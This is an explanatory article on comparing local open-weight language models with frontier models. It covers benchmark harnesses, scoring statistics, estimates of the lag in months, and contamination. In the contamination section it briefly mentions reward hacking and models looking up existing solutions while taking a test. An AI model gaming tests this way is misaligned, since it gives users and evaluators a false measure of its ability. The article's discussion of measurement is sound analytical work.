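# Comparing local open-weight AI models with frontier benchmark scores

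## What is being compared when a new model's scores appear

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Developers of large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, run each new model on dozens of benchmarks and publish the results on release day, usually in a table alongside competitors' results. Most models in these tables run in the developers' own data centres, and customers reach them over the internet. Other models are free to download, and some fit on a good laptop. People who run these at home read the tables too, hoping to learn how far the newest model is ahead of their own.

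OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a typical case. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, ends with about forty rows of results for six models. It lists Astra at 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests models on command-line tasks; and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions.

Suppose a reader had downloaded Qwen3.8-27B three weeks earlier. Alibaba released the model on 14 August, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (2026) that it had outscored Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, on SWE-bench Pro and OSWorld-Verified. OpenAI's table includes neither test. It includes OSWorld 2.0, but that is a newer test with different tasks, and OpenAI used only the part that works without internet access. The table also omits the reader's model, since all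 six models it lists are closed. If the reader finds a GPQA Diamond score for Qwen elsewhere, factors other than the models can also affect the difference between the two percentages.

### Open-weight, local and frontier models

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what text the model produces. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, whether or not the developer publishes the data and code behind it. Developers mostly don't publish these. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found none with the account of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires. A local model is an open-weight model that runs on the user's own hardware. A frontier model is one of the most capable publicly available models at a given date. Its developer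 usually keeps the parameters private and sells access through a service.

Much of the confusion about the gap comes from treating "open-weight" and "local" as one category. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes the model that the Chinese company introduced in July 2026 as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B has 27 billion, about a hundredth as many. 凤凰网 also describes a larger open-weight Qwen3.8 model with 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at any one time. That model needs a data centre, while the 27-billion version can run on a home graphics card once compressed.

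Headlines that put open models close behind the frontier usually refer to models that almost nobody can run at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, reports an average lag of four months for the most capable open-weight releases. An August 2025 estimate in the same collection puts the lag at up to a year for models that run on consumer graphics cards. Mozilla sorted models by the hardware they need and found that the best one for a single server was ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best one for a single graphics card was twenty-three points below.

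### How a benchmark turns answers into a number

Building a benchmark begins with the tasks. For *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of professional work from the company Mercor, the researchers sorted descriptions of the work done in several jobs into 18 categories and gave the result to the contributors who wrote the tasks. They also published the tasks and testing software online, so outsiders can see exactly what a model was given.

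The harness is the software around the model during a test, including the prompts, the tools, the loop that lets the model act, and the limits and retries. It puts a task into a prompt and sends it to the model. If the model responds with a tool request, such as opening a spreadsheet, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or hits a limit.

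A grader then marks the answer. An answer key is enough for multiple-choice questions, and a program can run tests on code. Open-ended answers need a person or a second model to mark them. For HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, OpenAI used its older GPT-5.4 to mark the answers and then adjusted the marks for length.

In the simplest case, the score is the share of tasks the model passed, but even that depends on how many attempts the tester allows. On SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so a table could accurately report either figure. The average also has a margin of error, which release tables seldom include. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) does include it, along with the effort level, the type of harness and the number of attempts.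 On APEX-Agents in June 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 49.6% ± 3.9 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 45.0% ± 4.1. The two ranges overlap, so the ranking is less secure than "2nd on APEX-Agents" suggests.

### The settings behind a score

A benchmark score measures a whole configuration, and the model is one part of it. The settings in the table below all affect the score. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

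| Setting | What it is | How a home run may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | the trained numbers | a much smaller model, perhaps from the same family |
| Numerical precision | how many bits the computer stores for each parameter | about 4 bits, to save memory |
| Inference engine | the program that runs the parameters to produce text | a desktop application in place of data-centre software |
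| Chat template | the exact text format, with special markers, in which the model expects messages and tool calls | a converted copy, sometimes with errors |
| Sampling settings | the rule for choosing each next token from the model's probabilities | the application's defaults |
| Harness | prompts, tools, loop, limits and retries | a chat window or a general coding tool |
| Token budget | how much the model may read and write for one task, its reasoning included | whatever the memory and the user's patience allow |
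| Tasks | the questions or jobs | the user's own |
| Grader | the key, program, model or person that marks the answers | the user's judgement |

Write F(A, s) for the score of frontier model A under settings s, and F(B, t) for the score of local model B under settings t. The difference that a reader sees splits into two parts:

F(A, s) − F(B, t) = [F(A, s) − F(B, s)] + [F(B, s) − F(B, t)]

The bracket with both models is the gap between them under identical settings, which is what the reader wants. The bracket with only B is the effect of switching the local model between settings s and t. It is zero only if s and t are the same or their differences don't change B's score.

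Harnesses can change scores a great deal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports Astra's results on the same games with two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. At maximum reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works before it answers, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. At low effort, it scored 17.5% and 98.0%. Changing the harness therefore raised the same model's score by about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. OpenAI's table lists 99.9%, which Astra scored at high effort with the Provider Adapter.

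ARC Prize now reports scores from both a shared minimal harness and the company's own harness, because they measure different things. The shared harness gives a cleaner comparison between companies, while a company's own harness is closer to what its customers get. Anyone who wants to compare a local model fairly faces the same choice, because "equal settings" could mean one plain harness for both models or the best available harness for each.

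OpenAI's footnotes contain further examples. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, scored 5.5% on a set of 20 recent browser vulnerabilities under a limit of 300 turns, and 11.5% at similar settings when it ran into fewer limits. On the coding benchmark FrontierCode, Astra was given an added instruction to avoid needless test files and follow the conventions of the codebase. The rules behind the scores for Anthropic's models also vary by benchmark. Claude's BenchCAD results include three modifications Anthropic made to the test, but for OSWorld 2.0 OpenAI used the official version without Anthropic's modifications.

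Each score in the table is also the best OpenAI got at any effort level. Astra's six Provider Adapter results on ARC-AGI-3 ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%, and the best came at high effort, two levels below the maximum. That pattern looks more like chance than an effect of effort, and reporting the best of several noisy results raises a score a little.

The row for parameters can also include whether a second model answers questions that the first declines. Anthropic's safeguards make Claude Fable 5 decline many questions about biology and chemistry, and customers can have an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer in its place. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI measured 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Across Vals AI's whole suite of tests, the same change lowered Fable 5's average score by only about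 a fifth of a point.

In *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) describes running the model on a laptop from a compressed 17-gigabyte file. His application allowed 8,192 tokens per conversation by default, and the model used them all on reasoning, even for trivial problems. Alibaba had set the default reasoning effort to "extra high". After Willison raised the limit to 262,144, one request for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle took 21 minutes and used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for output. Someone testing the model with the application's default limit would have recorded failures on problems that the model could solve with a higher one.

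### The leading models in December 2026

| Model | Developer | Kind | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | frontier, closed | 9 November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | frontier, closed | 17 November 2026 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | large open-weight | 23 October 2026 as a service; weights due by 4 November |
| Ergo | Amazon | open-weight | 1 December 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | open-weight, home size | 14 August 2026 |
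| Qwen4-35B-A3B | Alibaba | open-weight, home size | early December 2026 |

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines many benchmarks into one Intelligence Index, where the two frontier models rank first and second. The company's *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives Anthropic's model 65 points, at maximum effort and with the fallback model for refusals switched on. At that setting, an average task in the index took 44 minutes and cost $26.54. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra at about 62, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Single benchmarks can reverse the order. OpenAI reported a lead of 5.5 points over Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. But Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) notes that Fable's result leaves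 out nine tasks in which the fallback model had stepped in, so the two averages cover different sets of tasks.

Among the large open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro came unusually close to the frontier. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) noted that it scored 55 on the index on the day it was released, two points above GPT-6 Astra and three below Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's cheaper model. By 14 November, LLM Reference's *Best Open Source LLMs (2026)* (2026) listed it as the first choice for self-hosting. Amazon's Ergo, which The Rundown AI reported on in December, is an American alternative to the Chinese models that dominate this group.

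Artificial Analysis revises its index, so values from different dates are in effect results from different tests, and the difference between Kimi's 55 and Fable 5.2's 65 can't simply be read as a ten-point gap. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 in OpenAI's September table, 53 when Willison wrote in October, and about 57 in mid-November, by which time Artificial Analysis had moved from version 4.1.1 of the index to version 5.

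Among models small enough to run at home, about 20 to 40 billion parameters, the two strongest candidates come from Alibaba. The newer is Qwen4-35B-A3B. TechNode reported on 4 December that Alibaba had released the model's weights and had designed it for local use and coding (*Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context*, 2026). Going by Alibaba's usual naming, "35B-A3B" means 35 billion parameters with 3 billion active at a time, which lets the model answer quickly on modest hardware. Qwen3.8-27B uses all 27 billion of its parameters for every token, so it is slower, but it may well remain the better choice for hard problems. Most of the published results for Qwen3.8-27B come from Alibaba's own tests.

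### From the headline score to the user's experience

Several factors separate a model's announced score from what a person notices when using it. Each can make the gap between local and frontier models look wider or narrower than it is, and a careful comparison at home can control only some of them.

1. Whoever publishes the comparison picks a unit, such as percentage points, odds of success or months of lag, and two models that look close in one unit can look far apart in another.
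2. A developer may have trained the model on the benchmark's own questions, by accident or otherwise, or on tasks that closely resemble them.
3. The benchmark's owners either publish the tasks, which makes such training easy, or keep them private, which makes the results harder for outsiders to check.
4. The developer chooses prompts, a harness and a budget for the test, and the user then works with others.
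5. The user runs a smaller model than the one in the headline, compresses it to fit the available memory, and relies on software that may mishandle its chat template.
6. The user's own work differs from the test tasks in subject and length, and in what counts as a good result.
7. The user forms an opinion from a few dozen conversations, or borrows one from online votes and forum posts by people who had other tasks and other settings.

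## Points, odds and months: the units of the gap

Release tables give the gap between an open-weight model and the frontier in percentage points. Government testers tend to fit a statistical scale whose units stand for the odds of solving a task, and headlines usually give the gap in months. A gap can shrink in points while it stays the same in odds. A fixed gap in odds can equal two months in one year and four in another, because the frontier doesn't advance at a constant speed.

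### Percentage points

A score of 75% on 500 tasks is an estimate of how often the model would succeed on tasks of that kind. Another 500 tasks would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error describes the typical size of that variation, and for a model that solves a share p of n tasks it is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.75 and n = 500, this comes to 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. An interval of two standard errors on either side of the score covers the true rate about 95% of the time, so the score is 75% plus or minus about 4 points. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gives a similar result of 75.3 ± 2.0 on a coding test of 489 tasks. The ± 2.0 is one standard error, so doubling it gives the 95% interval.

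Comparing two models combines two such errors. If one model solves 75% of 500 tasks and another solves 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, and the 5-point lead could be luck. The comparison is more precise when both models take the same tasks and the tester publishes the result for each task, but release tables give only totals. Suppose the leader solved 40 tasks that the other model failed, and failed 15 that the other model solved. The 445 tasks on which they agreed don't show which is better. The standard error falls to about 1.5 points, and luck becomes a poor explanation for the same lead.

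Many current tests have far fewer than 500 tasks, because long agentic tasks are expensive to write and run. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists 66 tasks for Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 40 for its version of the physics test CritPt. At 58%, roughly the score OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 66 tasks give a standard error of 6 points. Artificial Analysis runs each task several times, which averages out a model's luck between attempts but doesn't make up for the small number of tasks.

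Even without sampling error, a percentage point has no fixed meaning. If a model solves a share p of the tasks, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), so solving half the tasks gives odds of 1 and solving three quarters gives odds of 3. The table shows a threefold advantage in odds at different levels of difficulty.

| Weaker model's score | Score with three times the odds | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
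| 1% | 3% | 2 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 97% | 99% | 2 |

The ceiling effect compresses the scores in the bottom rows. A local model that scores 97% where a frontier model scores 99% looks nearly equal, yet it fails three times as often. On 500 tasks, those scores are 15 failures against 5, so a few wrong answer keys could hide or create the whole difference. The top row shows the same problem at the floor, on tests too hard for both models.

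Mixing easy and hard questions doesn't solve this. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions of similar difficulty separate models well in a narrow range. Varying the difficulty widens the range but leaves only a few questions at each level, which makes the results noisy. Tests also become outdated. The newsletter writer datamager treats a test as finished once the best models are expected to score above 90% on it. By that rule GPQA was finished by August 2026, though OpenAI's September table still included it.

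### Odds and the ability scale

Odds behave better than points because the difficulty of the task cancels out. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this exact. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success is the difference between them:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ − δ

Solving for p gives the one-parameter logistic model, which CAISI uses:

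p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. For two models A and B attempting the same task, subtracting one equation from the other removes δ:

ln(odds of A / odds of B) = θ_A − θ_B

The ratio of their odds is therefore the same on every task, easy or hard. In the table above, it stays at three while the difference in points rises from 2 to 25 and then falls back.

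Natural logarithms are awkward to read, so CAISI rescales θ to make a 400-point gap mean tenfold odds, as in chess ratings. Each unit of θ becomes 400/ln 10, or about 174 points, and a gap of G points multiplies the odds by 10^(G/400). A gap of 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8, and a gap of 191 points multiplies them by 3.

To estimate the abilities, the evaluator starts with a table of which models solved which tasks. A program then finds the values of θ and δ that make these results most likely. Adding the same number to every θ and every δ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary, and scores on different evaluators' scales can't be compared directly. The method's main benefit is that the models don't all need to have taken the same tests, because the fit accounts for how hard each model's tasks were. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 15 benchmarks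 and 35 models.

The fit relies on the strong assumption that one number describes a model's ability and that the same tasks are hard for all models. An open-weight model that is good at code and poor at long documents violates this assumption, and its fitted score falls somewhere between its abilities in the two areas.

Epoch AI relaxes a different part of the model by giving each benchmark a slope as well as a difficulty. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works with whole benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the expected score at σ(α(C − D)), where C is the AI model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the slope. It compares two equally difficult tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a puzzle test from the same series as ARC-AGI-3, has a slope of 0.21. An AI model that rises from 140 to 150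 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

How much an ECI point changes the odds therefore depends on the benchmark. A gap of 8 points, the average Epoch found for early 2026, multiplies the odds by about 1.9 on WeirdML and by about 5.4 on ARC-AGI. Epoch fixes the scale by convention, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, since scores near the ends give little information about ability.

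### Months

The lag of an open-weight model is the time since frontier models first reached the score it has now. This measure looks backward from the open model. A forward-looking measure is the time from a closed model's release until an open model matches it.

A forward-looking lag has no final value until an open-weight model catches up. By 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had been out for 24 days and no open-weight model had matched it, so its lag was more than 24 days. An average that includes only completed catch-ups will leave out the slow ones. A backward-looking lag always has a value, but it doesn't reflect how far the frontier has moved since. If Fable 5.2 had been twice as large an advance, every open model would have had the same backward-looking lag.

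The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests, as estimates of how long open-weight models took to match OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview show. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 in January 2025. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind at release. That is exactly the time since o1-preview came out, so by that account R1 matched it as soon as it was released. For *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues ran their own selection of reasoning tests for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They found R1 about 12 points short of o1-preview, and dated the catch-up to a revised R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a LessWrong post, reported that no open model had matched o1-preview's advance on the WeirdML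 benchmark after eleven months.

A lag in months is roughly the gap in ability divided by the speed of the frontier. On datamager's own ability scale, the open-weight Kimi K3 stood at 1,846 in August 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,900. datamager considers two rates of recent progress, 519 and 302 points a year, which convert the 54-point gap to about five weeks and about nine weeks respectively. So a lag can shorten because open models improved, or because the frontier sped up while the gap in ability stayed the same.

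#### Epoch's four months

Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the open-weight model with the highest ECI and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag is the number of days between those two dates.

The word "significantly" is needed because ECI values are uncertain. Epoch estimated this uncertainty with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing a random set of the existing benchmark results, with repeats allowed, and refitting the index. This shows how much the index would move if the available results had been slightly different. If the open model came out ahead of the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up. The average lag was four months, and the average vertical gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about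 the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch's October 2025 estimates were three months and about 7 points.

The rule is lenient toward open models. When Epoch required the open model's estimate to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, has an estimate of 151.6, with an interval from 148 to 159. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 five months before, so under the strict rule K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. Under the lenient rule, closed models with somewhat higher estimates can still count as matched, so noisier benchmarks would shorten the measured lag. Six months is probably the better estimate of when an open model will equal today's frontier model, and four months of when the two will be hard to tell apart.

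#### Raschka's 93 days

Raschka, who writes about machine learning, made the most recent estimate on 3 December 2026. He used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, whose *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate across the company's tests. Fable 5.2 led with 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

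Raschka also gives the lag on the day the weights came out, which was 64 days for Kimi on 4 November and 175 for Ergo on 1 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a new open model cuts it, so an average over all days, like Epoch's, is longer than an average over release days. Release-day lags for earlier models varied a good deal. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and Kimi K3 was 95.

#### Mozilla's 4.4 months

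Mozilla measured the gap by the length of task a model can finish, a unit that is easier to picture. The research organisation METR estimates how long a skilled person would need for each task in its collection, then finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, that was about 12 hours. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data and estimated that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind, which it equated with frontier models finishing tasks 1.74 times as long.

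The speed of the frontier connects the two numbers. Mozilla estimates that task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open ones. At the closed-model rate, a 4.4-month gap corresponds to a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, in task length. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla calls its fit a simplified reproduction, and small changes in either slope would move that date by months.

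### One closing gap and eighteen that stay open

Extrapolations of this kind have a poor record. In mid-2026 a popular chart showed the open-weight lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shrinking steadily since the summer of 2024. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended the line to zero to get the date in the title, a prediction he did not mean entirely seriously. On that day Raschka found the best open-weight model three months behind the frontier, though on a different index.

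Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then repeated the calculation for each of 18 benchmarks that Artificial Analysis had measured. The average lag stayed almost constant over the whole period, at just under five months. On the coding index, open models went from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag grew moderately.

The two results are compatible because the lag of an average differs from the average of the lags. Say a closed model scored 50 on a coding test and 50 on a knowledge test a month ago. An open model that now scores 70 and 30 has the same average, so it is one month behind on the combined index. But it might be a year behind on the knowledge test alone, and it could be ahead on the coding test. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to the single number because it hides which capabilities the open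 models are matching. The closing line is more accurate for someone who uses a local model mainly to write code, while the flat line is more accurate for most other uses.

Cloutier and colleagues handle changing tests differently. They divide the history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents), choose new tests for each, and measure how long open models took to match the era's first leading closed model. They find that this time halves with each era. In the agentic era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The trend has only three data points, and it depends on a judgement about which model opened each era. GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the tests they chose, but they started the agentic era with Opus because most experts do.

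### The lag depends on the domain and on who measures it

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups compared it with earlier closed models within a few weeks. Their estimates of the gap range from just over three months to nearly seven. The comparisons include those by CAISI, SemiAnalysis, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and yaroslavvb (2026). AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking skills, and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index.

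| Measurement | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, by yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Overall ability, by CAISI | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Agentic tests, by Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cyber ability, by CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Long simulated attacks, by AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

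CAISI found a shorter lag in cyber than overall, while Epoch AI found the reverse. In October 2026, Epoch put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind in cyber, compared with four months overall in its May estimate. The two cyber estimates differ in at least three ways. Epoch's top open-weight model was GLM-5.3, a later model than CAISI's GLM-5.2. Epoch's cyber index draws on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working attack from a known weakness, while CAISI used a smaller set that also included puzzle-like hacking challenges. The frontier had also moved sharply in the meantime. AISI describes two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, as among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before that jump, so CAISI's lag doesn't reflect it.

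AISI's two rows cover different kinds of task. The 70 short tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw in a program. The long ones ask a model to work through a simulated company network, and the main example has 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that example, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers the long tasks weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and it can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. It also notes that it did little to get the best out of the open models, so their true lag may be slightly shorter.

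Outside cyber, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The top score on that test had gone from 28% to 80% in ten months. If it had risen steadily, seven months would equal about 36 percentage points. On a test where scores barely move, the same seven months might equal two or three points.

### What moves a lag while the models stay the same

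Release dates are the simplest cause. Moonshot began to offer Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service 52 days after Fable 5.1's release at the start of September. The weights came out 64 days after that release, and Raschka wrote 93 days after it. Each date gives a different gap for the same parameters. Only the last two are relevant to people who run models themselves, because they couldn't download the weights until November.

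Closed models are released at intervals, so a small difference in score can also shift the lag by the whole time between two releases. An open model that scores just above a closed one is matched to that model's release date, but if it scores just below, it is matched to an earlier model's date. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a model every 51 days on average in the agentic era, compared with every 213 days for frontier models in the first era. A near miss could therefore add seven months to the lag in 2023, but less than two months now.

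Public release dates also don't mark when a company first had a capability. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic, they assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable 5. If the release had come immediately after training, Ergo's lag on 3 December would have been about 291 days instead of 177, with no change in either model. Raschka and Epoch both warn that closed developers may have stronger models than the ones they sell. These delays make open models look closer than they are to the leading companies' internal models. Users choosing between downloading a model and subscribing to one can ignore the delays, because they can't use unreleased models anyway.

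The measured lag also depends on which tests an index includes. Artificial Analysis' revisions lowered the top score on its Intelligence Index, which by datamager's account went from 69 in August 2025 to 61 a year later. Version 5.0.1 omits GPQA Diamond and the programming test SciCode, which were in version 4.1.1, and replaces Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harder 4.0. A lag computed across two versions is meaningless. Computing it within the new version is sound, but the result can differ from the old version's if open models were stronger on the removed tests.

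An item response scale lessens the problem because it estimates a test's difficulty separately from the models' abilities, so adding a hard new test doesn't by itself make the models look weaker. datamager rebuilt the history this way, holding the scores of older models fixed, and found that open-weight models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months after its release. The result still depends on which tests are included. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its four-month estimate of the gap may be too short, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers train harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 on private ones.

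## Contamination and training toward the test

"Training on the test" is one possible reason for the longer lag on private tests, but the phrase can mean several things that affect a score differently. A model may have been trained on the exact questions, or on thousands of new tasks in the same format. Some of what people call cheating happens after training, when a model looks up the answer or a developer decides which results to publish.

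### Five practices and a hard case for each

| Practice | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Exact items | The training data contains the benchmark's questions word for word | The model can recall answers |
| Paraphrased items | The training data contains reworded or translated versions of the questions | The same, but a search for matching text misses them |
| Leaked solutions | The answer reaches the model apart from the question, in training or while the test is running | The model can copy the answer |
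| Benchmark-targeted training | The developer trains on new tasks made to resemble the benchmark | The score may rise more than ability at other work |
| Selective reporting | The developer runs many benchmarks and publishes the favourable ones | Each score is genuine, but the table misleads |

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It includes exact questions, paraphrased questions and solutions that leaked before the test, but not solutions that the model finds while taking the test.

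A web page that quotes a benchmark question without its answer is a borderline exact match. It counts as contamination, but it gives the model less to recall. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a filter that splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage, so a document that copies only the question gets a lower match score than one that copies everything.

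It is hard to say when a paraphrased test question becomes a new question. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, suggest asking whether keeping the benchmark secret would have prevented the exposure. Secrecy would have prevented exposure to a translated question, since the translator had to see the original, but not to an old textbook problem that happens to follow the same template. The distinction also affects scores. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger (2026) found that training on items with the same content as a test question but different wording raised accuracy on the benchmark's other items by up to 22 points, while training on items that were only similar in topic gave no such gain.

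Leaked solutions can come from ordinary documentation. One task in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark of 500 bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects, can only be passed by adding a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't clearly ask for. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows GPT-5.2 recalling, while working on the task, that version 4.1 of the web framework Django had introduced the parameter. A programmer who knew Django's public release notes would have had the same advantage, but this is still a leaked solution because the notes revealed a detail that the hidden tests required. Keeping the benchmark secret would not have prevented the leak, since the notes were public before the benchmark existed.

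Looking up a solution during the test is also hard to classify, because programmers often search the web. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a post from the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain accepts that some tests should allow it. The problem arises when the search finds an existing fix for the bug in the task.

A training environment is a set of practice tasks with tools and an automatic grader. A model attempts the tasks, and training reinforces whatever earned a good grade. If a developer buys an environment that mirrors Terminal-Bench, with the same kind of command-line jobs and checks but entirely new tasks, that is benchmark-targeted training without contamination. If the vendor reworded Terminal-Bench's own tasks instead, the environment contains paraphrased items, whether or not the buyer knows. Practice on new command-line tasks is a legitimate way to get better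 at them, but the gain may not carry over to other tests of the same skill. In Spiesberger's experiments, which used reworded items, most of the gain did not carry over. It did extend to unseen items of the same benchmark, so holding back part of the benchmark would not have exposed the problem.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, a harder coding test from the data company Scale AI, on the grounds that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The complaint was justified, because researchers from Scale AI and Reflection AI later repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks, as Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. The timing could still look like selective reporting, since The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the retraction to 8 July 2026, the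 week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol. The decision also makes it harder to compare OpenAI's newer models with Qwen3.8-27B, whose SWE-bench Pro score came out a month later.

### Searching the training data

The most direct way to find contamination is to compare the training data with the benchmark. The developers of *K2-Horizon* look for any eight tokens in a row that a document shares with a benchmark question, extend the match one token at a time, and remove documents that score 0.85 or higher. They found that contamination was rare in all their data. Their method doesn't catch paraphrases or translations, which may be far more common. Spiesberger searched the published training data of the Olmo models for items with the same content as a test question. The data contained equivalents of 76% of the CodeForces test set and all of MBPP, another programming benchmark.

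Since most developers keep their training data private, outsiders usually have to infer contamination from how a model behaves.

### Writing a parallel test

One way to do that is to write a new test as similar as possible to the old one and compare the scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of arithmetic word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each annotator saw three GSM8k problems with a given number of steps and wrote new ones with the same number, without help from a language model. A second group solved every problem, and the researchers discarded those where the answers disagreed. They then trimmed the new set, called GSM1k, to 1,205 problems so that the sizes of the answers also matched.

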